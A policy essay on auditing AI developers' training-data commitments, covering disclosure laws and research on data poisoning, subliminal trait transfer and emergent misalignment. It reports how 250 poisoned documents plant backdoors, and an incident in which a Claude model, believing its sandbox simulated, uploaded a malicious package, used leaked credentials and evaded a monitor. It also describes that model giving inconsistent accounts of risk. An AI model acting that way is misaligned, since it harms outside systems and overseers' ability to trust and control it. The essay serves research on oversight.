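Somebody has to read a sample of the text to find out whether the filter does what its name suggests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility of having a trusted AI model read the sensitive data and report only a conclusion that is safe to share. The paper estimates that this could be feasible in one to four years, but warns that models would have to become harder to jailbreak and that a model capable enough for the work might not be trustworthy.

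A fingerprint can show that nobody has changed a label since the developer recorded it, but not that the rater followed the rubric. To check the rater's work, the auditor could have independent raters relabel a sample. They would disagree with some of the original labels even if everyone had been careful, so the auditor would need to know how often the developer's own raters disagreed with each other.

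In reinforcement learning, a developer could commit to the grader's exact software and record every score. Liu and Sharma's leaderboard can already store an evaluation's inputs and outputs in this way, though it doesn't check the scoring. Secure hardware could attest to which grading software ran, but the attestation would still be valid if that software had a fault like the ones that let graders at Anthropic and OpenAI see the models' reasoning.

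Finally, these methods check only the run that the developer chooses to present, so a developer could keep flawless records of several runs and show the auditor only the best. Choi and colleagues include the number r in their seed so that developers can run several experiments on the same data. An auditor who issued the single-use numbers for Training Witnesses could count registered runs but not unregistered ones.

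To find unregistered runs, someone would have to monitor the computers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that capture network traffic in a data center, combined with random checks of records that the operator committed to in advance. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* treats verifying the absence of undeclared training as a separate problem. It proposes checking whether a data center's work is compartmentalized, as running finished models naturally is and frontier training can't be. Both approaches target large-scale computing, and a short fine-tuning run would probably be much harder to notice.

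## From a kept commitment to an alignment claim

Suppose an auditor confirms that the invented developer trained its model on exactly the data it had committed to. The model picks the harmful action in 7% of the 4,000 scenarios, below the 10% limit, and the developer announces that the model is aligned. No developer seems to have made this argument in full yet, but it would need five premises:

1. The commitment was precise.
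2. The run followed the commitment.
3. Data decisions like these tend to produce the behavior that the developer claims.
4. The developer measured that behavior with a test it had fixed in advance.
5. The model behaves in use as it does in the test.

By itself, a data commitment can secure only premise 1, and only if the developer includes details such as the classifier's version. It makes premise 2 possible to check, but somebody still has to check it. Premise 4 requires a separate commitment to the test. Premises 3 and 5 are claims about how models work, and better record-keeping can't make them true.

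Premises 1 to 3 let outsiders infer the model's behavior from its training data, and premises 4 and 5 let them infer it from a test. At present, neither inference is reliable enough to use without the other. If the test perfectly predicted behavior in use, outsiders would need the training data only to learn why the model behaves as it does. They could do without the test if researchers could reliably predict behavior from data.

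### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Premise 3 has some support. In *Alignment Pretraining*, for instance, adding documents about well-behaved AI, amounting to about 1% of the training data, made models choose the misaligned option far less often. But data can also have effects that nobody would expect from reading it.

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from another model's output, even though the output seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows their procedure. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that refers to cats and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. They then ask the student 50 questions, such as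 what its favorite animal is. The student often becomes more likely to name cats.

A fondness for cats is harmless, but *Phantom Transfer* (2026) used the same idea to pass on a favorable attitude toward a target such as the United Kingdom. The attitude transferred despite two rounds of filtering. The researchers first deleted every example that matched any of about 100 patterns, including "British" and "Parliament". They then told another model about the attack and had it check each remaining example three times, discarding any that seemed even slightly favorable.

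The invented developer's synthetic documents could have the same problem. If the model that wrote them had a bad habit, the developer could keep all three of its promises and still pass the habit on to the model it trains.

How much of a teacher model's bias passes to a student depends on how similar the two models are. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compares students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how often a student favored the teacher's preferred animal more than every control did, and how much its preference typically rose in those cases.

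| Teacher and student | Share of runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

So the effect is usually weak between unrelated models, although one student with different starting weights and data order gained 61 points. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, but some larger models also resist the effect. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that, of three models, Qwen was the most affected and Ministral was largely insensitive.

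Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the model. But Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they updated all of a model's weights. In their smallest models, much of the preference came from how often the teacher used each number. Random numbers with the same frequencies preserved 40% to 92% of the effect, so an auditor who counted the numbers might have noticed something that a reader would miss. In larger models, they preserved only 5% to 36%, so counting wouldn't be a dependable check.

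As a more practical precaution, the commitment could name the model that wrote the synthetic data, along with its version and instructions. The auditor could then also test that model for more than one trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students, the models trained on a teacher model's data, can pick up traits related to the teacher's, which a test for the teacher's own trait would miss.

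### Narrow training with broad effects

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the first example, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on code with security flaws. The model then suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and called for the eradication of humanity.

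According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models didn't become broadly misaligned when the training examples presented the insecure code as teaching material, so the flawed code alone didn't cause the misalignment. A commitment that described the data only as "code with security flaws" would fit the datasets with and without this framing, although only the one without it had this effect.

Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with bad advice, flawed reinforcement learning tasks, and even examples that look harmless individually. To study it more systematically, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested the models on 3,202 questions about eight kinds of behavior, including deception and flattery. They left out questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with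 good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, so fine-tuning on those prompts was not enough to cause it.

They also found problems with how earlier studies had measured the effect. Many had used at most about 50 questions, and some fewer than ten. The reported rates could change with the choice of questions, grader or scoring threshold. Models with nearly the same overall rate could also misbehave in quite different ways, so a developer that published one alignment score could miss a change from, say, flattery to deception. The comparison is itself limited because the researchers trained each model only once on each dataset.

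Nobody has settled why the effect occurs. One theory is that narrow training strengthens a misaligned persona that the model had already learned. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that it weakens the effects of the model's earlier alignment training. Developers might do best to change the pretraining data if the persona theory is right, but they should probably worry more about the last stage of training if the second theory is. Until researchers know which is right, a developer can't be confident that it has committed to the right precautions.

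### A few hundred documents

Data can also give a model a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. An attacker can plant one by putting text on the public web and waiting for a developer to collect it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much text this takes. They trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on datasets containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

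Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages of training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a backdoor can survive them. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models that would later operate a computer, then gave the models ordinary, clean post-training. In the most effective version, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 93% of the test prompts. Ordinary tests didn't reveal the backdoor, because the model did about as well on them as an unpoisoned one.

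This more complicated attack seems to need more than a few hundred documents. In a less effective version, reducing the poison to about 2,500 documents cut the success rate from 20% to 1.4%. But the attack worked better on larger models, and the largest one tested had only 4 billion parameters, so frontier models could be more vulnerable.

The invented developer could honestly commit to a dataset that someone else had poisoned. If the dataset had 500 million documents and 250 were poisoned, an auditor who read 300 at random would have about a 1 in 6,700 chance of seeing any of the poisoned ones. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to read about 6 million documents, and would still have to recognize a poisoned one.

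These experiments show that an auditor can have every document and still miss the one fact that matters, so Premise 3 is stronger for a recipe that has already worked in several similar models than for one that only looks sensible. The experiments don't show that training data is generally unpredictable. In each case, researchers were looking for surprising effects, and nobody knows how often such effects arise by accident in a large commercial run.

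### When the model suspects a test

Premise 5 is getting harder to defend. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, reports that in testing, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

To see why this matters, suppose the invented model suspects a test in 96% of the 4,000 scenarios, or 3,840 of them. It picks the harmful action 5% of the time when it is suspicious and 50% of the time when it isn't. The number of harmful choices would be

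3,840 × 5% + 160 × 50% = 192 + 80 = 272

That is 6.8% of the scenarios, so the model would pass. If it rarely suspected a test in ordinary use, it would choose the harmful action there about half the time.

The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can suspect it is being tested and still act the same way. If it is equally suspicious during ordinary work, the test could still be representative. But a count of written suspicions may miss some. A 2026 overview, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, describes a Mythos model that behaved as if it knew it was being tested, though its written reasoning didn't mention it.

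More realistic tests should help. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates the settings in which people use models. But realism is hard to achieve, partly because other models often write the messages that are supposed to come from people, and the tested model may notice this.

### Anthropic's incidents

A 2026 assessment by Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database.

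Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. When the investigators showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it mention possible harm more often but didn't significantly change what it did. It abandoned the original upload plan only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet.

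Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of anything this severe. The company had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A developer could commit to its tests years in advance and still leave out the situation that matters.

The investigators then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In all the harmful runs, the model thought something about the situation was fake, and this time it was right. Anthropic therefore doesn't know how well these rates predict real-world behavior.

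People usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. These models seemed more willing to do harm when they thought nothing was real, so a test could also make a model look worse than it is. An auditor can't correct for suspicion by adding a few points to a score, because the error could go in either direction.

### What a commitment can do without proving alignment

A defender of data commitments could accept all of this and reply that a commitment is useful even if it doesn't prove alignment. It can expose a false statement about training, help investigators find the cause of a failure and, over many runs, show which data decisions predict good behavior.

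Exposing a false statement requires only premises 1 and 2. If the invented developer says it used a cutoff of 0.8 throughout, an auditor can refute that by finding one training document that scored 0.9. The auditor doesn't need a theory of how data shapes values or a test that the model can't recognize.

The Mythos 5 case shows how records of data decisions can help explain a failure. Anthropic trained two versions of the model. The first version's reinforcement learning included a few tasks meant to teach good conduct, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the second version because it doubted their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found the second version much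 more usable, so Anthropic released it.

Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left out those tasks. It later took a copy of the model from partway through training and continued training it on a wider range of them. This second version had a median score of 2 for *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence to suit what it is already doing, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The investigators still found no single root cause for the incident, and the second version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so nobody can be sure how much the missing tasks contributed.

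Anthropic could investigate this because it had its own records. If it had committed to the tasks beforehand and logged their removal, outsiders would have learned about the change when the model came out instead of after the incidents, though the log wouldn't have proved that the change was dangerous. A commitment would also help people investigating a poisoned model, because once they knew the trigger, they could search the committed data for documents containing it.

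Learning which decisions predict behavior would take longer. Suppose two recipes produce models whose rates of harmful choices differ by 3 points on average, and each recipe's results vary by a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (3 / 3)² ≈ 16

runs with each recipe. No company trains that many comparable frontier models in a year, and Anthropic notes that changes in its data mix already make its own models hard to compare. Developers would have to combine their records or rely on smaller models. Even then, the companies that chose one recipe might differ in other ways from those that chose another.

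This reply succeeds, but accepting it means giving up the original argument. It justifies commitments as evidence about training and material for research, so a developer that relies on it shouldn't present a kept commitment as proof that its model is safe.

### "We removed these documents" and "the model is honest"

The invented developer might say, "We removed every document that scored above 0.8 on our classifier." This claim depends only on premises 1 and 2, so an auditor can check it against the data.

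Small changes in wording can make the claim much harder to support. "We removed the harmful documents" would be false in the earlier example, because the filter missed many of them. "The model lacks dangerous knowledge" also depends on premise 3, though filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues give that version reasonable support.

The claim that the model is honest depends on all five premises, and even premise 1 is a problem because the developer has to define honesty. None of the developer's three data decisions is specifically about honesty, and the 4,000 scenarios measure harmful choices. A model could avoid harmful actions and still tell users it had finished work that it never did.

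Mythos 5 shows how difficult it can be to define honesty. When investigators asked whether its actions might cause real harm, it said yes 27% of the time when it thought the answer would stay private and 13% of the time otherwise. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time. Anthropic concluded that some of the model's answers couldn't be honest reports of what it believed, but found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being misleading. Some people would call that dishonesty and others self-deception. A developer that promised an honest model would need to say beforehand which of these would break its promise.

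### Auditing the recipe or the model

If the link from data to behavior is so uncertain, auditors might do better to examine the finished model instead of the data decisions. Users interact with the model, and its behavior reflects everything that happened in training, including errors that nobody recorded. Examining it also doesn't require the developer to reveal its data.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals because a deceptive model could appear harmless when it recognizes a test. With that access, evaluators can look for signs that the model suspects a test but doesn't write this down, or alter its internal activity during a test to see whether its behavior changes.

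These methods have weaknesses too. One tool Anthropic used translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language, but the translations can contain fabricated details. Anthropic also checked whether a monitoring system, in which another model reviews Claude's actions, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half.

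Oversight of this kind may also get harder. In May 2026, AISI published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report based on 25 expert interviews that examined how auditing and monitoring could deteriorate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected.

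The two kinds of audit tend to miss different problems.

| Problem | Auditing the recipe | Auditing the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Test scenarios leaked into the training data | A search finds exact copies | The auditor may see only a good score |
| The developer dropped tasks that taught good conduct | The deviation log shows the change | The effect may look like normal variation |
| The model inherited a trait from the one that wrote its synthetic data | The auditor learns which model wrote the data, but may not notice the trait | A test finds the trait if it covers it |
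| Fine-tuning on a narrow task had broad effects | The data may look harmless | Broad tests have a good chance of finding them |
| A few hundred documents planted a backdoor | The auditor will probably miss them, but can trace them once someone finds the trigger | The auditor will probably miss it without the trigger |

An auditor who can examine either the model or the training recipe, but not both, should examine the model, at least if the claim is about behavior. But an auditor can use the recipe to decide what to test. Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 without tasks that teach a model to accept failure when a task is impossible, and had never tested it on a security exercise with no permitted solution. An outside auditor who knew about the missing tasks would have had good reason to try such an exercise.

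## Who sees the commitment, who checks it, and what a breach costs

An outside auditor can use a developer's recipe to choose tests only if the developer shares it with them. Developers have commercial and legal reasons to share it with as few people as possible, but that leaves fewer people who can notice if the developer breaks the commitment.

### Three ways to file the same plan

The hypothetical developer could publish its three data decisions in full before training. It could instead publish only a fingerprint of the plan and reveal the plan later, or show it to an auditor. It could also file the plan confidentially with its government, as Anthropic proposed in 2023 for large training runs.

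| Design | Who can detect a breach | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone who gets evidence about the run, such as employees, rivals or researchers | The secrecy of its recipe |
| Sealed commitment | The auditor, and later the public if the developer opens the plan | Its freedom to rewrite the plan, and its secrecy toward the auditor |
| Confidential registry | Officials, if they can also inspect the run | Its secrecy toward the government, with some risk of leaks |

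Even under full publication, which sounds like the strictest option, the public would see a developer's promise to use a cutoff of 0.8 but not the cutoff it actually used. A breach would probably come to light through an employee, a lawsuit or a contradiction in the developer's later documents. If the model recited a document that the filter should have removed, that would be suspicious but not conclusive. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that language models can complete passages word for word without having trained on them.

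If the plan is sealed, an auditor with access to it and to the training records can compare the two in full, and competitors learn nothing. The public has to trust the auditor until the developer opens the plan. A developer that had broken its promise would prefer never to open it, so the commitment should include an opening date. Outsiders should treat a missed date as a breach.

A government could require every developer to register its plans and could number the entries, which would make it harder to hide runs that went badly. But the public might never hear about a breach. Competitors could also obtain registered plans through official channels. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that companies already use the US Freedom of Information Act to spy on one another, so a US registry would need clear protection from such requests.

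A developer could also choose a different design for each decision. The hypothetical developer could publish its promise to hide the model's reasoning from graders, because competitors would learn very little from it. It could seal the classifier and the synthetic documents, which would be more useful to them.

### What the law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act and California's two main AI transparency laws don't require developers to disclose data decisions before training. Their deadlines depend on when a model reaches the public.

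| Law | What the developer publishes about data | When | Labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, training summary | A summary of training content on the Commission's template | By the time the model goes on the market | No labeling rules |
| California AB 2013 | A high-level summary of datasets, covering twelve topics | Before public release or a substantial modification | Types of labels, but not the rules behind them |
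| California SB 53 | No dataset summary; a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | The report is due by deployment | Not covered |

AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has the most detailed list of required disclosures. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), developers must describe the purpose and method of any cleaning, processing or modification of the data. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) adds that they must give the date they first used each dataset in development. An auditor could compare those dates with a commitment, although the developer supplies them after the fact.

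The law also covers later stages of training, since AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* defines training to include fine-tuning, testing and validation. But a developer could describe its labels as "preference rankings" without revealing what it told raters to prefer.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An early version required a description of each dataset, according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Shen and colleagues report that after industry groups objected, legislators required only a "high-level summary" and allowed general ranges instead of exact dataset sizes.

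Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continued, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November but had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

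SB 53 deals mainly with catastrophic risks. As enacted in 2025, it requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer could therefore make a data commitment more binding by including it in the framework, but the law doesn't require this.

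### Three weaknesses of disclosure laws

In January 2026, Shen and colleagues identified three fallacies in data disclosure policies. The first is to assume that the required information serves the stated purpose, when there is often a *specification gap* between the two. For example, people can't find out whether a model was trained on their personal data unless they can search the dataset, and no current policy lets them do that. Information about data may also be the wrong kind for judging whether a model is biased. A developer can correct for unrepresentative data through the design of its training algorithm, which no disclosure rule covers, so a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

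The second fallacy is to assume that companies will comply. Campaigners often compare data summaries to nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues think the comparison should worry them. In 1994 the FDA sampled foods at random and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both US agencies that regulate food labels later stopped random sampling. California's AB 2013 doesn't provide for audits or name an agency to enforce it. The state attorney general can probably sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

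The third fallacy is assuming that disclosure will improve what companies do. It will only do so if people understand the information, have a better product to switch to, and switch. If every good model trains on much the same web text, customers can't punish a company for using it.

A precise commitment would narrow the specification gap only on whether the training run followed the plan, and it wouldn't provide anyone to enforce it. Shen and colleagues suggest, as a research direction, committing to datasets before training and proving that every update used only the committed data. They caution that cryptography depends on exact matches, so fingerprints alone can't show that a dataset contains no near-copies of a document.

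Guha and colleagues are more skeptical about telling the public about training data. They argue that disclosures work best when people can understand, act on and verify them, and that test results usually meet these conditions better than information about training data does. A buyer may not be able to predict how a model will behave from a list of its sources. Meta, for instance, trained its Galactica model on carefully selected scientific texts, and it still produced false science. This is a good argument against expecting consumers to read data plans, but it applies less to auditors.

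Guha and colleagues also suggest that developers register their pre-release tests, including the test data and metrics, as is done for clinical trials. The evidence they cite on registration is mixed. Hedge funds misreported less after they had to register, but almost 55% of the clinical trials in one sample had violated federal reporting rules. When an executive order told US federal agencies to publish lists of their AI systems, at most half of the agencies known to use AI did so.

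### Secrecy, lawsuits, misuse and delay

xAI's complaint makes the trade-secret objection forcefully. It argues that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In reply, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works that it took from other people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief arguing that large companies control information the public needs about how AI systems work.

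Both replies work better for the sources of data than for the recipe. A developer may have no good claim to secrecy over a scraped web page, but it may have spent millions of dollars learning how heavily to weight that page. The March ruling concerned high-level summaries, so it doesn't settle whether a government could make developers publish exact data weights. A sealed commitment mostly avoids this problem if the auditor keeps the plan confidential and doesn't also work for a competitor.

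The threat of copyright suits is a harder problem. Shen and colleagues point out that complying with AB 2013 can expose a developer to claims far more expensive than the penalty for ignoring it, so a developer might rationally break the law. Sealing the plan helps only partly, because a court can order a developer to open its records. In one case against OpenAI, a court allowed copyright owners to inspect training data.

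Developers could start with the data that matters most for alignment. They write or commission many of their demonstrations, labeling rules and rubrics, so these should raise fewer copyright problems than scraped books. Synthetic data can raise contract problems instead. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and a developer that had done so might not want to name the model that wrote its documents. A commitment can also help a developer that is sued over a book it didn't train on, because an expert could search the committed dataset knowing that nobody had altered it since the suit began.

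Publishing a plan could also help people who want to corrupt the model. With the invented developer's classifier, they could rewrite harmful text until it scored below 0.8. If they knew which websites the developer weighted heavily, they would know where to plant poisoned documents, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 such documents. Guha and colleagues note that social media platforms have made a similar argument against revealing how they moderate content.

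The developer can partly solve this problem by publishing its plan after it has finished collecting data but before training starts, when it is too late for poisoners to affect that run. They could still use the information against the next model if the developer kept the same sources and classifier. Filters and source lists are therefore good candidates for sealing, even if trade secrets aren't a concern. The case for hiding general labeling principles is weaker, since Anthropic already publishes its constitution.

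Developers also worry about delay. Filing a fingerprint takes little time, but waiting for approval could take months. Guha and colleagues distinguish registration, which informs the government, from licensing, which requires its permission. They warn that many registration schemes come to work like licenses, and that paperwork can delay fixes to a model. A data registry could limit these delays by letting amendments take effect as soon as the developer files them. The developer could then repair a bad filter right away, and the auditor would judge the change later.

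An audit would still cost money, which would burden a small developer more than a large one. Audits might reasonably start with companies that train frontier models and make public claims about alignment.

### Why firms would promise too little

The most troubling objection is that developers would commit only to what is vague or easy, and their responses to AB 2013 suggest that they might. OpenAI's posting lists public data, partners' data, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Shen and colleagues found Google's statement similarly brief and Anthropic's the most detailed of the three, but they found none specific enough to change how companies train models.

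Penalties could make this worse. Suppose a precise plan has a 40% chance of needing a change during the run, a vague plan has a 5% chance, and any departure costs the developer $10 million. The precise plan then has a higher expected cost:

(0.40 − 0.05) × $10 million = $3.5 million

The developer would save that money by promising that synthetic documents will make up "between 0.1% and 10%" of the data. Food companies responded similarly to a US rule on sesame. Shen and colleagues report that more products now list sesame as an ingredient, because companies are less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little.

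If developers were penalized only for departures from the plan that they hid, an honest developer would face no extra penalty for being precise. This wouldn't reward precision, though, so somebody also has to set a minimum level of it, for example with a standard form. An auditor could reject a plan that fell short.

A developer could also register many runs and publicize the one that went well. A compulsory registry would limit this for large runs, but fine-tuning can fall far below any threshold based on computing power. Companies also design around thresholds. Guha and colleagues note that Nvidia responded to US export controls by making slower chips that fell just under the limit. It might be better to tie the requirement to a model's release, when the developer would have to file a full list of the commitments and runs behind the model, signed by a named executive. The executive could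 lie, but would risk personal consequences.

### Who would do the comparing

Government agencies have legal authority but few people with the right skills. Guha and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government, and they consider it unrealistic for an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to audit AI systems at scale. An agency could more plausibly run the registry, set the form and check the auditors' work.

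Private auditors may depend on the company they audit. In randomized trials, environmental auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid from public funds than when the audited company paid them. The hiring-software company HireVue publicized an audit of its product, but it seems to have restricted what the auditors examined and let people read the report only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. The invented developer could similarly restrict an audit by letting the auditor check its filter but not its graders.

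To prevent this, developers could pay into a common fund, and a registry could assign the auditors and let them choose what to examine. Somebody would still have to check the auditors. In the United States, the public board that inspects accounting firms' work expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected for 2022.

Auditors also disagree when they have to use judgment. Guha and colleagues cite an experiment in which health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation. Auditors should rarely disagree about whether a document scored above 0.8, but they could easily disagree about whether raters followed a rubric, so they would need shared training and worked examples to audit labeling.

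Good records would make the work faster. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* gives the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version was running and who approved it, but these details are often scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails. The proposed audit trail would keep them together and would also cover human feedback, including preference datasets and the reward models trained on them.

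For a data commitment, such a trail could show who loosened the filter, what authority they had and whether anyone granted an exception. An auditor could then distinguish an approved change from an employee's mistake. The trail would also record the approval to start a large training run, and a company could make the commitment's fingerprint a condition of that approval. But the developer writes the entries, and tamper-evident storage can reveal altered entries but not missing or false ones.

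### What could happen to a developer that broke its promise

A developer can change its plan without lying. The false statement would usually come later, if the developer claimed to have followed the original plan. US securities law makes a similar distinction by protecting some forward-looking statements that turn out to be wrong. A law on data commitments could likewise protect plans but punish false claims of compliance at release. Without a new law, the FTC could treat such claims as deceptive advertising, and harmed competitors may be able to sue under the Lanham Act, a US law on misleading commercial claims.

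Customers could use contracts to penalize breaches. A hospital or government department could require the developer to specify its data commitment, disclose any changes within a set time and accept an audit. If the developer hid a change, the customer could cancel or claim a refund. This would give developers a commercial reason to make precise promises, but only large customers could bargain for such terms.

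An auditor could also refuse certification. Guha and colleagues describe SOC 2, a cybersecurity certification based on whether a company follows its own internal controls, not on a fixed technical standard. A certificate for data commitments could work similarly and let developers use different recipes. It should state exactly what the auditor checked, because customers might otherwise take "certified" to mean the model is safe. Refusal would have little effect on the developer unless buyers, insurers or regulators asked for the certificate.

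Reputational damage as a penalty requires no new institution, but it is unreliable. Medical journals refused to publish many of COMPare's corrections even when the evidence was public, and a sealed plan gives outsiders much less evidence. An auditor could at least publish a short entry for each model listing which decisions the developer kept, amended or broke. Journalists and customers could use the entries without seeing the recipe, and a developer would find it hard to hide that it repeatedly amended its filter after bad scores.
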